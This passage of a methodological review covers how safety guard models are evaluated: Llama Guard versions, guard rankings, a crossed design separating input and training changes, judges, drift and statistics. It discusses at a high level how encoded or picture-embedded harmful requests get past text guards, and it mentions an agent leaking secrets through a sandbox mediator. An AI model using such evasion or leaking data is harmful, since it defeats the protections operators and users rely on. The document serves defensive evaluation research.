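| Kang and colleagues, Llama Guard 1 to 4 | same items | differs | differs | differs if each version used its default categories | each version's own |
| Harsh and colleagues, 14 guards | same prompts, minus those a guard failed to classify | differs | differs | differs | each guard's own |
| Artificial Analysis, 15 models | same prompts in different templates | differs | differs | four kinds of set-up | each model's own |

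None of these tests includes images, so they can't show whether a guard can process them. Readers also can't attribute a difference between two rows to training data alone, because the base model usually changes too.

### Four versions of Llama Guard

Kang and colleagues found that later versions of Llama Guard cover more kinds of harm but do not always improve on common ones. On items based on Instagram's policies, average F1 over 23 risk categories rose from 29.4 for the first version to 60.5 for the fourth. Among the categories they highlight, F1 rose most on misinformation, from 4.5 to 69.2. But F1 on hate speech fell from 77.7 in version 3 to 73.4 in version 4. An operator concerned mainly with hate speech could therefore get worse results by upgrading from version 3 to version 4, even if average F1 rose.

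Kang and colleagues chose Instagram because its risk categories match those of Meta, which owns Instagram and makes Llama Guard. This choice favours the later versions. The paper also gives F1 for 12 domains and subdomains, from finance to code. Across these, the four versions average 26.4, 57.8, 44.1 and 45.9, so version 2 is well ahead of version 4. Version 2 leads in nine of the 12, and version 4 leads only in the three for social media.

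The largest drop is on items based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, where version 2 flagged 60% of the harmful items and version 4 flagged 3%. Version 4 may have lost the ability to detect these items, but it may also have a less strict threshold or a category list that excludes these risks. Llama Guard takes its category list as part of the prompt, so an evaluator could give all four versions the same list and see how much of the gap remains.

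A comparison of two sizes of Llama Guard 3 has a different problem. The version with 1 billion parameters had a higher average F1 than the one with 8 billion, 48.5 compared with 42.3. Kang and colleagues conclude that larger guards are not always better. But the smaller guard's scores look like guessing. Half the test items are harmful, so a guard that flags a random share *q* of all items has a recall of *q* and a precision of one half, which gives

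$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times q}{0.5 + q} = \frac{q}{q + 0.5}$$

In all 12 domains and subdomains, the smaller guard's F1 is within one point of what this formula predicts from its recall. In messaging, for example, its recall is 44.1%, the formula gives 46.9, and the reported F1 is 46.7. The larger guard has a lower average F1 because it misses many harmful items, but it clearly does better than guessing in several domains.

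### Fourteen guards in one ranking

Simpson's paradox cannot occur in a recall ranking if every guard runs on the same items, because a guard that is worse in every group will also be worse in total. The ranking can still depend on the mix of groups when different guards lead in different groups. The RealToxicityPrompts dataset supplies 85% of the items in Harsh and colleagues' test, including 73% of the harmful items and all of the harmless ones.

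For example, EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier, ranks 8th with a recall of 60%, and Llama Guard 4 ranks 12th with 33%. EthicalEye caught 71% of the harmful items in RealToxicityPrompts, compared with Llama Guard's 22%. On the other three datasets, EthicalEye caught between 7% and 31%, and Llama Guard between 63% and 93%. If the four datasets had equal weight, EthicalEye's average recall would be 33% and Llama Guard's would be 68%.

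Equal weights would also move Qwen3Guard from 1st to 6th, largely because it caught only 55% of the 154 items in StrongREJECT, a set of requests that models should refuse. Equal weights are no more correct than the original ones, since they count a dataset of 154 items as much as one of 31,583. An operator should weight the datasets by how closely they resemble the service's traffic.

The rows also don't cover the same items, because Harsh and colleagues excluded outputs that they could not classify. This matters a great deal for GuardReasoner. Its recall is 51.1%, but its misses were only 39.0% of all harmful items, which implies that it caught 40.7% and that the remaining 20% had no usable verdict. Counting those as blocks would raise its recall to 61.0% and move it from 10th to 8th, while counting them as passes would drop it to 11th. Harsh and colleagues also prompted GuardReasoner for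 a one-word answer, although its developers had trained it to reason first.

The labels may also have an input problem. The researchers evaluated only prompts but labelled the RealToxicityPrompts items by averaging the toxicity of each prompt and its continuation. If the guards received only the prompt, some items were labelled "unsafe" partly because of text that no guard received.

Harsh and colleagues conclude that larger guards are not safer and describe an inverse correlation between size and performance, but the correlation they report is slightly positive and not significant (*r* = 0.21, *p* = 0.48). It also could not isolate the effect of size, because the guards differ in training data, policy and threshold as well.

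### The benchmark made with NVIDIA

Four of the 15 models in Artificial Analysis' comparison are NVIDIA guards. Artificial Analysis states that it conducted the analysis independently, and it publishes the prompts and the weighting, so others can check how these choices affect the results. All the models classified the same 7,232 prompts from three public datasets, and the headline score is the plain average of the three F1 scores. This keeps ToxicChat, which has 70% of the prompts, from dominating the score, but it also gives each prompt in XSTest, the smallest dataset, roughly eleven times as much weight as one in ToxicChat.

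F1 depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items. If a guard caught 90% of harmful prompts and flagged 5% of harmless ones on both ToxicChat and XSTest, its F1 would be 70 on ToxicChat, where about 7% of prompts are toxic, and 92 on XSTest, where 200 of 450 are unsafe. Artificial Analysis also reports recall and the share of safe content allowed, which do not depend on this mix.

The policies differ more than the prompts do. Some guards ran with their built-in policy, some with a template from their developer, and others with a policy that Artificial Analysis wrote. Two general-purpose models received a short classification instruction. Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-safeguard a detailed policy with definitions and six examples, but gave ShieldGemma two sentences. WildGuard may also have an advantage because one of the three test sets comes from the same project as its training data.

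A few pairs of rows are much closer to a controlled comparison. NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B appears with reasoning on and off, with the same weights and the same prompt apart from a mode marker. Another useful pair is gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, a version OpenAI fine-tuned to apply written safety policies. Both the weights and the instructions differ in this pair, so we can't tell from their scores how much each change contributed. Running each model with both sets of instructions would separate the effect of the fine-tuning from that of the policy text.

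## How to design a comparison that separates the two causes

Few published experiments on guard models test both the old and new weights with both the old and new input. The table lists what the main experiments changed, what they held fixed, and which explanations their results don't separate.

| Experiment | Changed | Held fixed | Still mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecipherGuard | decoder and LoRA, separately and together | base guard, harmful requests | better detection and blocking of the encodings themselves |
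| CREST on IndicSafe | original text or translation | weights, items | input and training, in its comparison with other guards |
| Zhang and colleagues, channel test | text or picture | wording, guard, target, judge | input and training, in the gap between WildGuard and GuardReasoner-VL |
| Probe study of encoded requests | encoding | weights, requests | content the guard never recovered and content the probe could not read |
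| Sreedhar and colleagues, labels or reasoning | what the guard learned to write | base model, source dataset | the reasoning and the knowledge of the larger model that wrote it |
| Alderete and colleagues, LoRA or full fine-tuning | fine-tuning method, answer format | training data | method and learning rate on the decoder |
| Demirkiran and Ernstberger, agent guards | one field of the record | weights, other fields | a useless field and one whose content appears elsewhere |
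| She and colleagues, retrieved documents | documents added to the query | weights, query | the documents and random variation |
| AgentDoG and its base models | training | prompt, trajectories | general skill and familiarity with the data source |
| AgentDoG and older guards | input, question and weights | trajectories | all three changes |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | context, model size, target | false-alarm setting | context and model size |

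Most of these experiments change only the input or only the training, so they can't show whether the effect of one would remain if the other changed. DecipherGuard covers all four combinations, but its test includes no encoded harmless requests.

### The crossed design

The full design has four guard conditions: old weights with old input, old weights with new input, new weights with old input, and new weights with new input. All four screen the same harmful and harmless items. The target also answers every item once with no guard.

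The harmless items should use the same encodings or picture formats as the harmful ones and cover similar topics at similar lengths. Otherwise a classifier can separate the two groups by format, topic or length.

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Would the new input help the existing guard? | old weights, new input against old input |
| Would retraining help without the new input? | old input, new weights against old weights |
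| Once the new input is in place, is retraining still worthwhile? | new input, new weights against old weights |
| Once the guard is retrained, is the new input still worthwhile? | new weights, new input against old input |
| Do the two changes overlap or reinforce each other? | the interaction, from all four conditions |
| Is a guard better at detection or only stricter? | block rates on harmful items at equal false-alarm rates |
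| How much harm does a guard prevent? | attack success without the guard minus attack success with it |

New inputs and new weights can both shift a guard's scores, so a threshold chosen for one condition may be too strict or too lenient for another. The evaluator should choose each condition's threshold using a separate set of harmless items, and also report results at the threshold an operator would use.

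The target doesn't have to run again for every guard condition. If a guard passes items on unchanged, its verdict cannot affect the target's answer. Let *g*<sub>ij</sub>(*x*) = 1 if the guard with weights *i* and input *j* blocks item *x*, and let *h*(*x*) = 1 if the target's unguarded answer is harmful. For *n* harmful items,

$$\text{attack success}_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\bigl(1-g_{ij}(x)\bigr)\,h(x)$$

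In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang and colleagues used this shortcut to test many thresholds without a separate guarded run for each. For all five guards, the calculated best-attack rate at the usual threshold was within two points of the rate from the guarded run. The shortcut also keeps random differences between target runs from being mistaken for differences between guards. It fails if the system sends the target a decoded or translated version of the request. In that case, each input condition needs its own unguarded run.

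One trained guard is a single sample of what a training method produces, so a developer who expects a small gain should train several copies of the new weights, as Alderete and colleagues did, and report the spread in scores.

The condition that combines both changes must not add a third. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a coding agent with no protection, with a guard, with a sandbox that restricts file and network access, and with both. The last condition also had a mediator, which sent approved requests from outside the sandbox. With the sandbox alone, they observed no harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another. The mediator made legitimate uploads possible again but also let secrets out. Singh and Srinivasa wanted to study this combination, but their four conditions can't be used to measure the interaction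 between guard and sandbox, because the fourth adds a new route for data.

### When the old guard cannot take the new input

When the new input is a picture, an evaluator cannot test "old weights, new input" directly on a text-only guard. The evaluator can instead convert the picture to text and run the old weights on that text, although the conversion may lose or alter some of the payload.

In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang and colleagues did this in several steps, to separate the effect of receiving the text from the effect of rewriting it. They ran WildGuard on harmful and difficult harmless requests in six picture formats, with Qwen2.5-VL doing the transcription and rewriting:

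| What WildGuard received | Harmful blocked | Harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text field | 9% | 0% |
| Transcript of the picture | 92% | 69% |
| Transcript reworded but not decoded | 42% | 46% |
| Transcript restated as a plain request | 69% | 48% |

(The 9% comes from one format that leaves a key phrase in the text field.)

The raw transcript is blocked more often than the restatement, and rewording the transcript lowers the block rate by 50 points. Comparing only the first and last rows would miss this and suggest that restating the request in plain language raised the block rate by 60 points. Rewording lowers the rate partly because it loses content. The transcript kept 79.6% of the original request's content words, the restatement 39.6% and the reworded version 25.0%. The same check failed with InternVL3, whose reworded text kept slightly more of the content than its restatement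 did, so Zhang and colleagues don't separate rewording from decoding for that target.

WildGuard with a transcript is also a stronger baseline for a new multimodal guard. It blocked 92% of the harmful requests in these formats, while GuardReasoner-VL blocked 69% in tests with one target and 77% with the other. But WildGuard also blocked 69% of the harmless pictures, so the higher figure doesn't make it the better guard. A fair comparison would need equal false-alarm rates. Still, a developer who compared GuardReasoner-VL only with WildGuard's 9% without a transcript would credit the new guard with a gain that a transcription step could largely provide.

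Transcription captures only writing, so it can't represent content such as a photograph of a weapon. For such content, the developer needs a base model that accepts pictures, and can train one copy on labelled text alone and another on labelled text and pictures. The first copy replaces the old weights in the comparison. This isolates the value of the picture training, but not the effect of switching from the old guard's base model to the new one.

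### Checking what the guard received

Every condition should use the same stored copy of each encoded request, and someone should read a sample of those copies before the run. For one encoding in *Blind, Not Weak*, the encoding model returned a refusal message for 26 of the 100 harmful requests. The file still had the right number of rows, but those 26 contained no attack, which made every guard look better. Leaving that encoding out changed the best-attack rates by 0 to 6 points.

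The text field needs checking too, by counting its distinct strings. A correct picture condition repeats one placeholder throughout, so the count should be one. This check would have revealed the requests that Zhang and colleagues left beside their harmless pictures, which caused a 74% block rate that should have been 0%. The count must compare whole strings. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang and colleagues found that many of their encoded requests began with the same long preamble, so comparing only the openings showed one distinct text when there were 100.

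A subtler mistake is to give the guard text that an operator would not have. WildGuard blocked 98 of 100 requests when the test software gave it the plain request behind each encoded one, compared with 28 to 30 when it received the encoded text. With InternVL3 as the target and encoding A, attack success was 1% when WildGuard received the plain text and 48% when it received the encoded text. A reader who saw only the 1% would think WildGuard had detected the encoded requests, when it had received the plain ones.

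Zhang and colleagues traced this mistake to a code release whose single prompt field did not separate the text the attacker sent from the text the benchmark recorded. They also checked four other code releases and a widely used benchmark, which stored the two texts side by side without marking which was which. The risk is real, but they found no other published result inflated this way, and so no evidence that the error is common.

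A run with the plain request can still be useful if the evaluator labels it clearly. It shows the block rate that the existing weights would achieve with a perfect decoder, which is 98% for WildGuard. If that rate were low, a better decoder would not be worth building.

The evaluator should keep each guard's exact input, or at least its hash, a short code that changes if the input changes. A hash can confirm that two conditions received the same input, but the evaluator needs the input itself to see what was wrong with it. Singh and Srinivasa saved the starting and final files, model requests, replies and network records of 410 agent runs. This let them rerun the test of task success on the saved files, and all 410 results matched the originals. Some of their earlier runs lacked such records, and they note that better logging later cannot recover the missing evidence.

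### Scoring the same replies again

An evaluator can count guard blocks without a judge, but needs one to identify harmful answers and the target's own refusals. The same judge, with the same instructions, should score every condition. If the judge has to change, the new one should rescore all the stored replies.

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang and colleagues replaced their first judge with a stricter one and rescored 60 conditions without querying the targets again. Attack success fell by 6.8 points on average, but by 12.3 points in the conditions with no defence. If they had scored the undefended replies with the old judge and the defended ones with the new judge, the defence would have appeared to prevent more harm than it did.

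They also had four judges score the same replies from tests of ECSO, a defence that has the target model review its own answer when a picture is present and rewrite it if it is harmful. Under all four judges, attaching an unrelated picture to an encoded request lowered attack success by a statistically significant amount, although the absolute success rates differed between judges by a factor of two to four. Their scores differed mainly on partly completed code that had the structure of an attack but no working harmful content.

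Agreement between judges does not show that the defence received the right input. The judges were right about the replies, but those replies came from runs in which ECSO had received the plain request, which a real attacker would hide by encoding it. When Zhang and colleagues gave ECSO the encoded text instead, the largest drop shrank from 63 points to 3.

Judges also vary from one scoring to the next. In one pair of runs, a target produced the same 100 replies both times, but 7 of the judge's verdicts changed. The total moved by only one point because the changes nearly cancelled out.

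Some judges also have input limits. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang and colleagues labelled 100 replies by hand and compared their labels with those of several judges. HarmBench's official classifier could not process 15 of the replies because they were too long. Across 40,000 stored replies, 8.6% exceeded its limit, and for one encoding the figure was 27.7%. The judge they chose had a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 with the human labels, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This level of agreement is good enough to compare conditions, but not to treat a small difference as exact.

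### Versions, dates and drift

A model's name may not identify its weights. Singh and Srinivasa's agent ran on a model with the tag "latest", which can point to different weights at different times, so they also recorded a fingerprint of the loaded model. When another company hosts the model, an evaluator often can't get such a fingerprint and has to rely on the version name and the date.

Results vary between runs even when the settings are fixed. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang and colleagues collected data for 18 conditions on more than one day. Attack success differed between days by 0 to 10 points, with a median of 2. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang and colleagues ran all their guard conditions three times on models they hosted themselves, with the temperature at zero. The best-attack rate still varied by up to 8 points for one target and 10 for the other.

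The remedy is to collect all the conditions together, in mixed order. Zhang and colleagues first tested ECSO with plain and encoded requests on different days. In four of these comparisons, the gaps were 33 to 60 points. When they repeated the four with both versions in the same campaign, the gaps were 23 to 49 points, with one falling from 38 to 23.

Incomplete records can also make different experiments look like drift. When the researchers grouped old runs by their recorded settings, some seemed to have drifted by 43 to 51 points. These runs were different experiments, but the recorded settings did not show whether there was an extra system message, or whether the payload was only in the picture or also in the text field.

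Block counts often vary less than attack success, as the channel test showed when the text-only guards had identical counts. For a small change to a guard, the evaluator should therefore measure blocks first, then use attack success to find out whether the blocks matter.

### What 100 items can resolve

Scores can drift by up to 10 points between separate runs, so a smaller gain may have nothing to do with the guard. Running both conditions together reduces this problem, but with only 100 items, McNemar's test still can't detect small gains. If five items improve and none get worse, *p* = 0.0625, so a gain of less than 6 points can't reach the usual 5% threshold.

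In practice some items get worse, so the required gain is larger. If 24 items change, at least 18 must improve, for a net gain of 12 points. Zhang and colleagues calculated that if improvements outnumber losses by two to one, a test needs 72 changed items for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a quarter of all items change, the test needs 288 items to detect a gain of about 8 points.

Detecting a gain of one or two points, such as the decoder's 1.74 points on the fine-tuned DecipherGuard, requires far more items. Ten encodings of one request don't count as ten independent items, because a request that is easy to detect in one encoding may be easy to detect in others, so the analysis should treat all versions of a request as a group.

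### Predictions, many tests and new requests

Researchers can usually find an explanation that fits data they have already seen, so registering a prediction beforehand gives a better test of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues did this for ECSO, predicting that the plain request helped mainly at the stage where the target judges its own answer. They then gave the plain request to one stage at a time, in four combinations of target and encoding. At the judging stage, it changed attack success by only 3 or 4 points, in either direction. At the rewriting stage, it lowered attack success by 18 and 26 points in the two combinations where the full effect was largest. The prediction was wrong, because much of the apparent protection came from having the target answer a different prompt rather than from better detection.

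Running many tests also makes false positives more likely. If none of 54 comparisons had a real effect, two or three would be expected to have *p*-values below 0.05 by chance. The Holm correction sorts *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/*m*, the second with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Zhang and colleagues divided their 54 comparisons into four groups in advance, one for each research question, and applied the correction within each group, which left 24 comparisons significant.

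In the crossed design, the four comparisons between neighbouring conditions form a natural group. With 100 items, the smallest of the four *p*-values must then be below 0.0125, which requires a gain of at least 8 points even if no item gets worse. An evaluator who cares mainly about one comparison can avoid this stricter threshold by naming it in advance as the primary test.

Correction doesn't help if the researchers adjusted the system until it worked on the test items. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang and colleagues made their design decisions on the first 100 HarmBench requests, so they reran all the guard conditions on the next 100 with the same settings and calculated the results once. Because the two sets contained different requests, they used Fisher's exact test, which compares separate groups, instead of McNemar's.

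Of 32 comparisons between the old and new requests, two had a *p*-value below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce, and neither remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Re-screening lowered the best-attack rate in all ten pairs of guard and target on both sets. The average effect of recovery alone grew from −5.3 to −10.0 points, which weakens the paper's claim that recovery achieves little without re-screening. With 100 items per set, moderate differences could easily have gone undetected.

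The researchers found the faulty encoding in the new set too, where 24 of the 100 requests had become refusal messages. They left both sets as they were because repairing only the new one would have changed the encoding quality as well as the requests, and either change could have caused any difference.

Testing on new requests shows whether a result depends on the original wording, but not whether it extends to new encodings. For a retrained guard, the developer should keep all versions of some requests, and at least one whole encoding, out of training. If the block rate rises on harmful items in that encoding but not on harmless ones, the guard has learned something beyond the formats in its training data.

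### What to report

A report that claims a gain from new input or new training should state:

- the versions of the guard, target and judge, the dates of the runs, and the guard's policy text and threshold
- exactly what each guard received, with stored inputs or hashes
- block rates on harmful and harmless items for all four combinations, or which combination is missing and why
- attack success and over-refusal with and without the guard
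- how many items changed in each direction in every comparison
- how many encodings failed and how many replies received no score
- the variation between repeated runs and between trained copies of the guard
- which predictions and comparisons the researchers chose in advance, and how many tests they ran
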